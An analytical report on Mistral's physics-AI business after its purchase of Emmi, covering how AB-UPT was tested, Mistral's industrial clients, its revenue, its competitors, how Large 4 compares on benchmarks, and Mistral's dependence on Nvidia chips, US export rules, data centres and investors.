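The published tests of AB-UPT use research datasets, which differ from the data a manufacturer would use. The SUV dataset consists of variations on two related car bodies, with the wheels, tyres and suspension unchanged. The team split it at random into training and test sets, so every test car closely resembles cars in the training set. A manufacturer's engineers would train the model on past vehicles and apply it to the next one, which may differ from all of them.

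The tests also measure agreement with a solver, which is an approximation. Luminary checked its simulation method against wind-tunnel measurements of a quarter-size model, which is reassuring, but AB-UPT was trained on the full-size simulations. AB-UPT's error relative to a real car combines its own error with the solver's, and a drag error below 1 per cent does not include the solver's.

Surrogates have already proved useful in engineering elsewhere. *Emerging Technologies for Astrophysics Missions* (2026), a workshop report, describes neural networks at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that calculate X-ray spectra in tens of milliseconds. The laboratory applied them to hardware design and became better at predicting ignition in its fusion experiments. The remaining problems the report lists are much the same as those found in AB-UPT's tests. They include getting varied enough training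 data, establishing trust in the output, and defining clearly when a surrogate may replace a full simulation.

The evidence is good enough for carmakers and aircraft makers to use AB-UPT to screen designs within a known family, with a solver checking the best ones. It is much weaker for new kinds of vehicle, rare failures and any decision made without a solver check. A manufacturer could run a more convincing test by training the model on its past programmes, predicting the next vehicle before running the solver, and publishing the errors, including the worst ones. Mistral's clients may be running such tests privately, but AB-UPT's published tests don't include one.

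## Whether manufacturers will buy it from Mistral

By December 2026 several large industrial companies had signed agreements with Mistral, but language models could do most of the announced work. Only BMW's agreement is mainly about predicting physical behaviour.

| Client | Announced | Length | Main work | Physics AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stellantis | February 2025 | Not given | In-car assistant, analysis of engineering data | None announced |
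| CMA CGM | April 2025 | Five years | Customer service, logistics, media | No |
| TotalEnergies | June 2025 | Not given | AI assistant, digital tools for energy sites | None announced |
| ASML | September 2025 | "Long-term" | Fault diagnosis, chip printing, inspection | Begun |
| Airbus | May 2026 | Five years | Licences for Mistral's full range | A possible use |
| BMW | May 2026 | Not given | Models trained on crash simulations | Yes |
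| EDF | May 2026 | Five years | Assistants for nuclear staff | No |

### What the clients have agreed to

BMW runs thousands of virtual crashes a week and has kept more than a petabyte of results, according to Fischer in *BMW Group and Mistral AI advance AI in crash simulation*. BMW wants to use these results to train what it calls Large Industry Models, which learn from one industry's engineering data. It supplies the data and crash expertise, and Mistral trains the models.

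It is less clear what kind of model BMW will get. In May Mistral described the work as building "multimodal reasoning models on engineering data", which sounds more like a language model that interprets crash results than a surrogate that predicts them. BMW promised better "crash simulation analysis", which could mean either, and the project may well include both.

BMW did not mention Emmi. Its agreement with Mistral came days after news of the purchase. Large carmakers rarely negotiate that fast, so BMW had probably chosen Mistral beforehand. If so, Mistral had a client for crash simulation before it had a specialised physics team, and may have bought Emmi partly to serve BMW.

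Airbus is buying licences for Mistral's full product range, to run on its own premises or in clouds it trusts (Airbus, 2026). It also gets access to Mistral's researchers and some influence over what Mistral develops next. Quartz reported that the deal runs for five years and that neither Airbus nor BMW had disclosed financial terms.

Airbus listed four "potential areas" of work and said that some had begun, without specifying which. Three call mainly for language or vision models: writing technical documents, recognising objects from on board an aircraft, and helping military staff with coding and cyber investigations. The fourth is engineering, where Airbus mentioned simulations to optimise aircraft parts but also general support for engineers during development and certification. Airbus could therefore use its licences for five years without running any of Emmi's models.

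Under its agreement with Mistral, EDF (2026) plans to train conversational agents to search the technical records of the French nuclear fleet and its construction sites. The agents are meant to help maintenance crews and the engineers working on the planned EPR2 reactors. EDF keeps ownership of the data and excludes the plants' control systems from the project. The agreement doesn't mention physics AI. The idea that it does probably comes from coverage of the launch, in which The Next Web listed EDF and CMA CGM among the first clients for a "physics-aware" product. NEI Magazine, which covers the nuclear industry, also described Mistral's physics simulation in its report on the EDF agreement.

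CMA CGM committed €100 million over five years in April 2025, in the only contract in the table with a published price. That €20 million a year gives some idea of what a large company will pay for language models and help installing them. Stellantis began with an assistant for drivers and the analysis of engineering data, then extended the partnership to the whole company in October 2025. Reuters' *TotalEnergies forms AI partnership with French startup Mistral* (2025) describes plans for an AI assistant and for tools to improve the performance of the oil company's industrial assets.

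Siemens Energy would be a natural buyer of physics AI because a turbine's efficiency depends on flow and heat. Mistral lists it as a client on its page for manufacturers but doesn't give the task, contract length or price. The page's slogan is "Trusted by a third of Europe's largest industrial companies", but Mistral doesn't say which companies it counts as the largest. If it means the top 30, ten clients would be enough. A company that used Mistral only to summarise contracts would also count as much as BMW.

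*EDF, BMW, Airbus*, an article in the trade publication ActuIA, also found few concrete details. The most relevant news since the summer is that customers have begun to evaluate Crashtral on their own crash data. These trials could lead to sales if the results are good.

### ASML as shareholder and client

ASML became a Mistral client and investor on the same day, signing a long-term agreement to explore the use of Mistral's models in its products, research and operations (ASML, 2025). Its €1.3 billion investment bought about 11 per cent of Mistral and an advisory seat on the strategic committee, according to Techzine's *Strategic partnership set to benefit ASML and Mistral AI*. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, took the seat, according to All About Industries' *ASML invests $1.4 Billion USD in Mistral AI*.

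ASML's stake gives it a reason to buy from Mistral and to praise it. At the price of the September 2026 round, an 11 per cent stake was worth about €2 billion, or €700 million more than ASML had paid. That gain is probably much larger than what ASML spends on Mistral's software. ASML could therefore sensibly use Mistral's tools even if a rival's were slightly better.

But ASML also has strong reasons to avoid bad software. Its most advanced machines cost well over €100 million each, and chipmakers lose money every hour one is down. After working with Mistral for a year, ASML invested in it again in September 2026, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. This is decent evidence that ASML thinks highly of Mistral, though not necessarily of its physics models.

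The best-known result from this work is in fault diagnosis. Mistral tells manufacturers that ASML "is identifying sub-system errors 70% faster". ASML (2026) claims only that "early pilots" identified certain sub-system errors more than 70 per cent faster while matching engineers' accuracy. The software searches error logs and service records, so it doesn't need a physics model. ASML did not say how many faults or engineers the pilots included, or how it measured the time.

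The figure is also ambiguous. A diagnosis that used to take ten hours would take three if the time fell by 70 per cent, but almost six if the work became 70 per cent faster. The "120 times faster" solution from the May launch would cut ten hours to five minutes. The two numbers presumably describe different tasks or stages of the work, so neither is a good guide to what another client should expect.

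Some of the other joint work is closer to physics. When a chipmaker prints a circuit, optical effects distort the pattern, so engineers alter the template in advance to compensate. ASML and Mistral are trying to make this correction better and faster, and ASML finished an early validation with a customer in January 2026, before Mistral owned Emmi. They are also working on electron-beam inspection, using AI to sharpen the images and help choose where to look. Work on surrogates for designing parts was at an earlier stage. In May, Mistral wrote only that ASML had "started working" with it on them. ASML reported in June that it had used AI to explore more than 12,000 designs, but did not credit Mistral.

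Other clients have financial links to Mistral too. Rodolphe Saadé, who runs CMA CGM, invested in Mistral's first funding round in 2023, as did Exor, Stellantis' largest shareholder. The French state owns EDF and, through Bpifrance, part of Mistral. These links make the client list weaker evidence of open competition than it looks, though they don't make the contracts improper, and investors often introduce a young company to its first customers. BMW has no such obvious tie, and it chose Mistral for a physics problem. If BMW used the resulting model on a new car, that would be more convincing than anything ASML has announced.

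### Revenue

Mensch told the Financial Times in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue was "north of $400m", up from $20 million a year earlier, according to Sharecast News (2026). Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Mistral's actual revenue in 2025 was $200 million, according to a Forbes profile cited in Tech Jack Solutions' *Mistral AI Reportedly Valued at $14B After $200M in 2025 Revenue*. The figures are consistent, since a steady climb in the annualised rate from $20 million to $400 million would produce about $210 million over the year.

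Mistral's revenue targets for 2026 are less consistent with each other. In April it forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of the year, according to *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round* (Deutscher, 2026). In May it said at its summit that it was aiming for €1 billion in 2026, according to VentureBeat. Even twelve months at $80 million would total only $960 million, or about €825 million. If revenue rose steadily from February's level to $80 million in December, the total for 2026 would be around €560 million.

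Mistral may have become much more optimistic between April and May, or it may have counted something else in the second figure, such as signed contracts or income from renting out computing power. Either way, €1 billion is a target, and reaching it would take an average of about €83 million a month.

Mistral has not disclosed its revenue from physics AI or broken down its revenue by industry. In September it reported more than 125 large business clients. If they supplied the whole €1 billion, each would pay an average of €8 million a year, less than half of what CMA CGM pays.

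By a rough calculation, Mistral would need ten physics AI clients for five years to recover €300 million on the purchase. This assumes that each client paid €20 million a year, as CMA CGM does for language models, and that Mistral kept 30 per cent, or €6 million, after paying for staff and computing. That is possible for a company with Mistral's contacts, but it is a lot for a product that customers had only begun to evaluate in December 2026. Mistral could also benefit indirectly if physics AI helped it win or keep contracts for its other products.

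### What else a manufacturer can buy

Most large manufacturers already have a supplier of simulation software, and the three main suppliers all offer their own AI. Siemens completed its purchase of the American company Altair in March 2025 for about $10 billion. Altair's PhysicsAI tool trains surrogates on a client's old simulation results, within the program the client's engineers use to set up simulations. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, bought Ansys, which has a similar product called SimAI, in July 2025 for about $35 billion. Dassault Systèmes, a French company, owns the design program CATIA and the solver Abaqus, and in February 2026 it announced a partnership with Nvidia to develop AI models for industry.

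These companies can add a surrogate to a program that engineers already use, so the client needs no new supplier and often no new security review. BMW and Airbus have chosen Dassault's platform for much of their engineering work. The vendors also own leading crash solvers, including LS-DYNA (Synopsys), Radioss (Siemens) and Abaqus (Dassault), whose results are the obvious training data for a crash model. They could make it harder or more expensive for competitors to train on those results.

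Solver vendors also have a reason to be cautious about surrogates. They earn a lot from solver licences, and a surrogate that removes most solver runs could reduce that income. Mistral has no such income to protect, so it might be more willing to push surrogates as far as their accuracy allows, though solver vendors could charge for predictions instead of runs.

Dassault is partly an ally, because its cloud business Outscale has offered Mistral's language models since 2024. A French manufacturer could therefore use Dassault for design and simulation and Mistral for text, with no need for Emmi's models.

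Nvidia gives away much of what a company needs to build its own surrogates. PhysicsNeMo, its open-source toolkit, contains training code and ready-made network designs, including DoMINO. In November 2025 Nvidia announced Apollo, a family of open physics models for developers to adapt. Nvidia earns money from selling processors, so it can supply Mistral, Siemens, Synopsys and Dassault at the same time. Many of Mistral's competitors therefore have access to good basic tools. Since an ordinary transformer came close to AB-UPT in Emmi's own tests, a carmaker with a strong data-science team may decide it can build surrogates itself.

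Specialised start-ups are the closest substitute for Emmi. PhysicsX, based in London, raised $135 million in June 2025 from investors including Siemens. Like Mistral, it sends its own engineers to work with clients. Neural Concept, which came out of the Swiss university EPFL, raised $100 million in December 2025 in a round led by Goldman Sachs. It sells software that lets a manufacturer's own engineers train and use surrogates, and its customers include carmakers and Formula 1 teams. Both have sold to engineers for longer than Mistral has. Neither trains large language models, but a client can connect one from another supplier.

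A manufacturer can compare these suppliers fairly cheaply. It could give each of them the same 100 simulations, hold back the results for its next vehicle and see whose predictions come closest. The manufacturer's data would be just as useful to Siemens or PhysicsX as to Mistral. This suggests that prices will fall unless one supplier's models are clearly better. CarBench found that AB-UPT predicted surface pressure slightly more accurately than its closest rivals. That lead might win such a contest but would not justify a much higher price.

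Mistral has the strongest case with manufacturers that want one company to supply language models, physics models and specialists, and want the models to run on machines they control. The number of such manufacturers depends partly on how good Mistral's language models are, because a manufacturer could instead connect an American general model to its CAD program and solver. It might then need only a small surrogate model from one of the companies above, or none.

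### Mistral Large 4 and its rivals

Mistral's competitor to those general models is Large 4, which it presented in October 2026. According to Mistral, the model has 1.05 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token, or fragment of text. Part of the network is divided into 128 "experts". *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) explains that a small routing network picks four of them for each token, and that the model always uses one further expert. This makes the model much faster to run than an ordinary one of the same size.

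It doesn't save memory, however, because any expert might be needed next. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1,050 gigabytes. A client using data-centre processors with 192 gigabytes of memory each would need six of them for the weights, and probably a server with eight. A large manufacturer can afford this, but a small supplier of car parts may not want to pay for it.

Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres. The licence lets a manufacturer download, modify and use the model freely, though anyone who offers it to others as a service needs a separate agreement. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mistral is pitching it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI.

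It scores well behind the leaders in independent tests. The table shows scores from late October to mid-November on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, in which Artificial Analysis (2026) gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Closed | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Closed | 60 |
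| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 59 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | Open, release promised for early November | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Open | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Open | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Open | 26 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks above all of these, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The preview of Large 4 scored 38 in the test that Downing reported, but on an earlier version of the index, so its lower score on the current one does not mean the model got worse. Version 5 relies more on private questions, which developers can't have included in training data, and on long practical tasks. The change widened the gap between the best open and closed models from 3 points to 12.

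Large 4 does better in coding. Mistral reports that it scored 48 per cent on an independent index of coding agents, matching GLM-5.3 with 47 per cent fewer tokens per task. In a blind comparison, graders preferred its code to GLM-5.3's in 64 per cent of cases, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's in 78 per cent.

Mistral's Large 4 is a good open model for coding, but it was not the best on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes. Mistral presented it as the leading open model on that test, with 19.7 per cent against 19.3 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. However, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that a newer version of the DeepSeek model scored 28 per cent at its highest effort setting.

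It is also cheap to use through Mistral. Maier gives the price as $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens, compared with $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) nevertheless called the model's running cost its biggest flaw. A low price per token doesn't help much if a model uses many tokens, and Mistral has since reduced the number Large 4 uses on at least some tasks. A client that runs the model itself also has to pay for the hardware.

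### How much the gap matters to engineers

The gap doesn't affect the physical prediction, because Crashtral's error in millimetres is the same whichever language model sends it the design. Once Mistral releases the weights, a manufacturer could use Crashtral with an American model. That would be good for Emmi's technology but would weaken Mistral's case for selling everything together.

It probably matters little for searching documents, as at EDF. The hard part there is finding the right page among millions, and staff can check the answer against the source. A good enough model running inside EDF's own data centre may be more useful than a better one outside it.

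The difference is much larger for agents that carry out a whole design study, because small errors accumulate over many steps. If a study takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98 per cent of the time, it completes about two studies in three without a mistake. At 95 per cent, it completes about one in three. These rates are illustrative, but a modest difference between two models can determine whether engineers trust an agent or redo its work.

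In engineering, a surrogate can partly make up for a weaker model, because it can score every design an agent proposes. A model that suggests many poor brackets does little harm if the surrogate rejects them in seconds, and at Large 4's prices a client can afford many attempts. Scoring doesn't catch errors in how the agent sets up the problem, which is where a more capable model would help most. If the agent applies a load in the wrong direction or confuses millimetres with metres, the surrogate will return a plausible result for the wrong problem.

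General indexes do not measure this kind of work directly. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' tests of agentic scientific research, robotics and interactive 3D scenes, but none of those involves preparing a crash simulation. GDPx, a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields including hardware design, chip design and materials science, is a closer match. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first. The best available evidence therefore suggests that a manufacturer wanting the most capable engineering agent should start with an American model.

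Even the best models still need supervision. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how the research organisation Epoch AI tested six of them, including those two, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Engineers would have to check results from either supplier, though they would probably find more to correct in Large 4's.

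The likely buyers are defence companies, nuclear operators and carmakers with secret designs. They are large enough to pay for it and may accept a weaker language model in return for control, especially if they want staff on site and would rather not use Chinese software. A medium-sized manufacturer with ordinary confidentiality needs and a Siemens or Ansys licence has much less reason to switch, because it can use the surrogate tool its vendor already sells and a stronger language model from the United States.

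## How independent Mistral's stack is

Mistral offers its clients protection from dependence on foreign suppliers, but it buys its own chips from an American company. How much protection a client gets therefore depends on the layer of the stack. Few sources estimate how long replacing a supplier would take, so most of the times in the table are rough judgements.

| Layer | Main suppliers | Who could withdraw it | Time to replace |
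|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Nvidia or the US government | Several years for a European chip |
| Data centres | French, Swedish and American landlords | The landlord, when a contract ends | About a year for a small site, two for a large one |
| Power | French and Swedish grids | Grid operators and governments | Two years or more for a large connection |
| Cloud | Mistral, Numspot, Microsoft | The provider | Days to months |
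| Language models | Mistral | Nobody, once the client has the weights | Weeks, with another open model |
| Physics models | Mistral | Mistral, until it releases the weights | Weeks, if the client has kept its simulations |
| Other software | Nvidia, open-source projects, engineering vendors | The vendors, for licences and updates | Months to years |

### Nvidia's chips

All the GPUs that Mistral offers in its data centres come from Nvidia, according to Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*. Some of the CPUs are also Nvidia's, and the rest use x86, the design sold by the American companies Intel and AMD. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million in March to buy 13,800 GPUs. That is about $60,000 per GPU, presumably including servers and networking.

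Nvidia is also a shareholder in Mistral and a partner in its largest planned data centre. It has little reason to cut Mistral off, since it would lose a customer and damage its investment. It could still raise prices, or serve larger buyers first when chips are short. The greater risk is that the US government stops Nvidia from selling to Mistral.

Mistral could buy from AMD, whose GPUs are probably the closest substitute. That would reduce Nvidia's power over it but not the US government's, because AMD is also American. Mensch has also considered designing a chip, telling CNBC in May that the company was "not ruling it out", according to NDTV. Digital Today reported that he said in the same interview that the time for Mistral's own chips would come and that they could make tokens much cheaper, but that Mistral relied on Nvidia for now. He gave no timetable. New AI chips usually take at least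 two or three years to design and bring into production, and Mistral has never made one.

US export controls might apply even to a chip designed in Paris. The foreign direct product rule extends them to some chips made abroad with American technology, and nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or design software.

### What American export rules could do

In December 2026 no American rule stopped Mistral from buying Nvidia's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, had introduced a new rule on 19 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide to it, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists five countries that now need licences for advanced chips: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule also formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025,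 which would have sorted the world into tiers, exempting France and Sweden, where Mistral is building, but not Austria, where Emmi is based.

The new rule does affect whom Mistral can sell to. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. About 300 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems reach it, based on Nvidia's published speeds. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world and also covers changes of use after export. Mistral can rent any number of GPUs in France to Airbus, but would probably need American permission to rent 400 to Alibaba.

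The rule's effect on Chinese models on Mistral's platform is less clear. In August Mistral announced that it would host GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Running a downloaded model for European clients is probably different from giving Z.ai computing power, but how the rule applies could depend on what the two companies have agreed.

American policy has also changed often. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, then drafted another worldwide permit scheme for AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026 without giving details. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the leaked version set lighter requirements for purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs. BTW Media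 adds that the department had considered tying exports of 200,000 chips or more to investment in American data centres or to government security guarantees, though these conditions never became law.

They still suggest what Washington might ask for. Mistral's 13,800 GPUs would have exceeded the lighter tier. At its one-gigawatt target, Mistral would have about 345,000 GPUs if it kept the density of its first site. The real number will probably be lower because newer chips draw more power. Even so, a European company building on that scale could face such demands if the idea returned.

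In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its AI models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known use of export control powers of this kind. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks such measures, dates the order to 12 June and its withdrawal to 30 June, 18 days later.

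A ban on chips would take longer to harm Mistral because GPUs already in French data centres would keep working. A developer, by contrast, can switch off a model on its own servers in an evening. Mistral would lose access to new chips, spare parts and perhaps software updates. It could serve its existing clients for some years but could not expand as planned.

Such a ban on France seems unlikely because Nvidia and Microsoft have a lot of money at stake in Mistral's data centres. But the June order also applied to allies, and few companies had planned for it.

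### Emmi's models on other hardware

Emmi's models depend on Nvidia much less than Mistral's language models do. Emmi released the code for AB-UPT, its airflow model, in PyTorch, a free framework that also runs on AMD's GPUs and on ordinary processors. The method requires no particular chip. Mistral has not announced plans to offer the physics models on GPUs other than Nvidia's, so a client that wanted this would probably have to arrange it as part of a project.

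The main drawback of running the physics models on CPUs instead of GPUs would be speed. NeuralDEM, Emmi's model for grains and powders, took about 30 times as long on 16 CPU cores as on a GPU. If Mistral's crash model slowed down by the same factor, predicting one moment of a crash would take four and a half minutes instead of nine seconds. An engineer who wanted 20 moments would wait an hour and a half, which is still much faster than a solver run that takes a day. The slowdown could be worse for the crash model, which is large for a physics model, but even then a manufacturer could predict crashes without any GPUs, though it could not run Large 4 at a useful speed that way.

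### How far China has replaced Nvidia

China has gone further than Europe, since Chinese companies use AI chips designed by Huawei and Alibaba, but it has not replaced Nvidia. In January 2026 the US government began to consider sales to China of the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post on a data-centre contractor's blog, estimates that the policy would allow sales of up to 900,000 of these chips, twice what China could make that year. If China bought them all, its own chips would make up only a third of the new supply. This is a rough estimate of permitted sales, not actual deliveries.

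Chinese companies have also gone to some trouble to use Nvidia's chips abroad. Quartz (2026) cites a source who thought hundreds of thousands of chips had moved through a gap in the American rules in about a year. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that, until the November rule, a company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. Chinese companies would be unlikely to have done this if domestic chips had met their needs. China could probably keep developing AI without Nvidia, though more slowly.

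### Mistral's data centres

Mistral has more control over its data centres. It announced its own cloud in June 2025 in *Mistral Compute*, arguing that AI infrastructure should not belong to "two or three powerful companies". Until then it had trained its models on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to BeBeez. Mistral began buying equipment in April 2025, received the first Nvidia racks in July and was serving users from them by February 2026. The first outside customers followed in March. This suggests that a company with money and a building ready can replace a modest amount of rented capacity in about a year.

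Mistral's main site, at Bruyères-le-Châtel south of Paris, has 40 megawatts for training models. Techzine described it as already operational in May. In 2025, Mistral planned to bring 18,000 GPUs online with two French companies, Eclairion and Scaleway, but the March 2026 loan covered 13,800. It is unclear how many were running by December. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 processors, so it had at least that many available across its sites.

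A 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis, also south of Paris, is meant for running models rather than training them. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) said it would be fully operational in the third quarter of 2026, while Techzine expected it in 2027. Mistral does not seem to have confirmed the opening, so the site's status in December is uncertain. The landlord is almost certainly Digital Realty, an American company listed in New York, which announced a 10-megawatt cluster for Mistral at its Paris South campus the same week (Digital Realty, 2026).

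Mistral's reliance on Digital Realty, an American data-centre company, matters less than its reliance on an American chip supplier. Digital Realty provides the building, power and cooling, but France has other data-centre companies, and Mistral could move its servers within months if it had to. No European company can supply an equivalent GPU.

The next large site is at Fouju, south-east of Paris. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports that Mistral has secured 96 megawatts there, which could grow to 200, and expects to start using them in early 2028. The whole campus is expected to cost €50 billion. Its backers are Mistral, Nvidia, France's state investment bank and the Emirati fund MGX, according to Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*. Objections could delay the project. Some of Fouju's 650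 inhabitants are worried, and the regional environment authority called its scale "extraordinary".

Mistral is also preparing a site in Sweden with the operator EcoDataCenter. Mistral aims to secure 200 megawatts by the end of 2027 and one gigawatt by 2030. Bruyères-le-Châtel, Les Ulis and Fouju add up to 146 megawatts, so Mistral is well on the way to the 2027 target if signed contracts count. If only working data centres count, Fouju will come too late, and Sweden and other sites would have to supply 150 megawatts by the end of 2027.

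Amazon is building a campus for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with a planned capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts. That is 44 times as much as Bruyères-le-Châtel and Les Ulis combined, and more than twice what Mistral hopes to have across Europe in 2030. Amazon also designed the first AI chips it installed there.

The gap matters much less for Emmi's small physics models. Mistral needs the large sites mainly for language models and for renting out computing power.

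### Who pays for the data centres

Mistral has put the cost of its data centre programme in France and Sweden at €4 billion. The $830 million loan from seven banks covers less than a fifth of that. Mistral has to repay the loan whether or not clients fill the data centres, so it has tried to sell capacity in advance.

In August, Mistral introduced European Compute Units, which clients buy now and exchange for computing time as Mistral builds the data centres. The first buyers were ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, CMA CGM and the state-owned Caisse des Dépôts. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they committed for about five years with no early exit. Banks are more willing to lend against signed contracts, but the clients take the risk that Mistral builds late.

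Mistral's largest customer is probably American. In July Microsoft agreed to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe (Dastin, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, Reuters). Microsoft and Mistral (2026) expect to use thousands of Nvidia's newest GPUs (Vera Rubin). Mensch declined to give details.

Under the deal, Mistral will rent computing power to Microsoft, reversing the usual relationship between European AI companies and hyperscalers. Mistral also gets a buyer before it has finished building the capacity, which European industrial projects often lack. But if Microsoft takes most of the new capacity, less will be left for European clients, and Mistral may find it hard to refuse Microsoft's terms when the contract is up for renewal.

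It also fits awkwardly with what Mistral had been asking of the French government. Eight days earlier, Stan (2026), in *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it*, reported Mistral's view that France should reserve its cheap nuclear electricity for European companies rather than sell it to American technology giants. Some of the electricity will go to Microsoft's services, although a European company will own and run the equipment and keep the profit.

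Power is the most European layer of Mistral's stack. France generates most of its electricity in nuclear plants run by EDF, and the national grid operator, RTE, supplies the connections. The limit is how quickly RTE can deliver the power. It plans to give the Fouju campus 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029, and Mistral can't speed this up much by spending more.

La Clé Publique argues that sovereignty requires a country to keep enough capacity and alternatives to have a choice, not to make every transistor. By that standard Mistral has made real progress with data centres, since it no longer has to rent nearly all its computing power from foreign hyperscalers. Its progress with chips has been very small because the practical alternatives to Nvidia are also American.

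### Models and other software

Mistral's claim to independence is strongest for its models. A client that has downloaded Large 4's weights can keep using the model even if Mistral goes bankrupt or changes its policy. Mistral could withhold only later versions. The client could also switch to another open model, although the strongest of these are Chinese. Downloading one takes hours, and testing it with the client's documents and tools would probably take weeks.

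Mistral's crash model, Crashtral, did not yet offer this security in December 2026, because Mistral did not plan to release its weights until January 2027. But a manufacturer that has kept its simulations can train a substitute using a published method or a rival's software. The substitute would be somewhat less accurate if Mistral's broad training really is better. The simulations would take much longer to replace than the model, but the manufacturer already owns them.

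The software that Mistral's models run on is more American than the models themselves. Most AI programs use Nvidia's chips through the company's programming platform, CUDA, and moving a large system to another make of chip can take months. PyTorch is open source, so Mistral can keep using the copy it has. Slurm, which Mistral's cloud uses to share its GPUs among jobs, is also open source, although Nvidia bought its main developer in December 2025.

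Europe is in a better position in engineering software. A manufacturer that relies on the American-owned Ansys could switch to Siemens or Dassault Systèmes, but its engineers would have to recheck their methods on the new solver. That could easily take a year or more for safety-critical parts.

### The September 2026 round and control of Mistral

Mistral's owners come from Europe, the United States and Asia. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, including the new money. According to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026), Samsung Electronics of South Korea led the round, with PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund as co-leads. PSG is an American firm that already owned shares. The Swedish firm EQT manages the Scaleup Europe Fund, which has roughly €5 billion, according to The Next Web's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*.

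The American investment firm Advent, the state of Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock joined as new investors. Existing shareholders that took part included the American firms Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Salesforce Ventures and Nvidia, along with ASML, BNP Paribas, Bpifrance and the Belgian bank Belfius.

FW.MEDIA calculates that investors in the round bought less than 14.3 per cent of the company, assuming all their money paid for new shares. Samsung bought only part of that. ASML had about 11 per cent before the round. Its stake would have fallen to about 9.4 per cent if it had bought nothing, but it did buy some shares, so it probably has a little more. No investor from the round therefore seems close to a majority, and the American funds would have to act together to have much influence as shareholders.

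These percentages don't show who controls Mistral, because a share can carry one vote, several or none, and investors often negotiate a veto over decisions such as a sale of the company. Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a form of company that lets shareholders arrange votes and vetoes largely as they like. The announcements of the round name the investors but don't give their votes. ASML has an advisory seat on the strategic committee, which is the main public fact about influence. The founders may well control the company, but the published information doesn't confirm it.

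Microsoft is also a shareholder, but it did not take part in the September funding round, according to Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*. Its influence probably comes much more from the computing power it has agreed to buy than from its stake.

Shareholders can't take back their investment, but they can refuse to provide more money or press for a sale. French law gives some protection against a sale the government dislikes. The economy ministry can review a deal in which an investor from outside Europe takes control of, or acquires more than 25 per cent of the votes in, a company working on sensitive technologies, including AI. A stock-market listing would spread ownership more widely. Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's finance chief, told Reuters that a listing was an option but was not under discussion.

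### The CLOUD Act and cloud services

The CLOUD Act covers data that a provider under American jurisdiction holds or controls, even on servers in Europe. A manufacturer's exposure depends more on who runs the model than on who made the chip. Nvidia does not normally hold the data that its GPUs process, so using its GPUs does not give American authorities a way to read that data. American shareholders do not give them a way either, if those shareholders have no access to client data.

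A manufacturer can run the same Mistral model in several ways.

| Where the model runs | Who holds the data | Could a US order to the provider reach it? | If the provider withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's own servers, with no outside connection | The client | No, because no provider holds it | The model keeps working |
| Numspot, a French cloud | Numspot | Unlikely | The client has to move |
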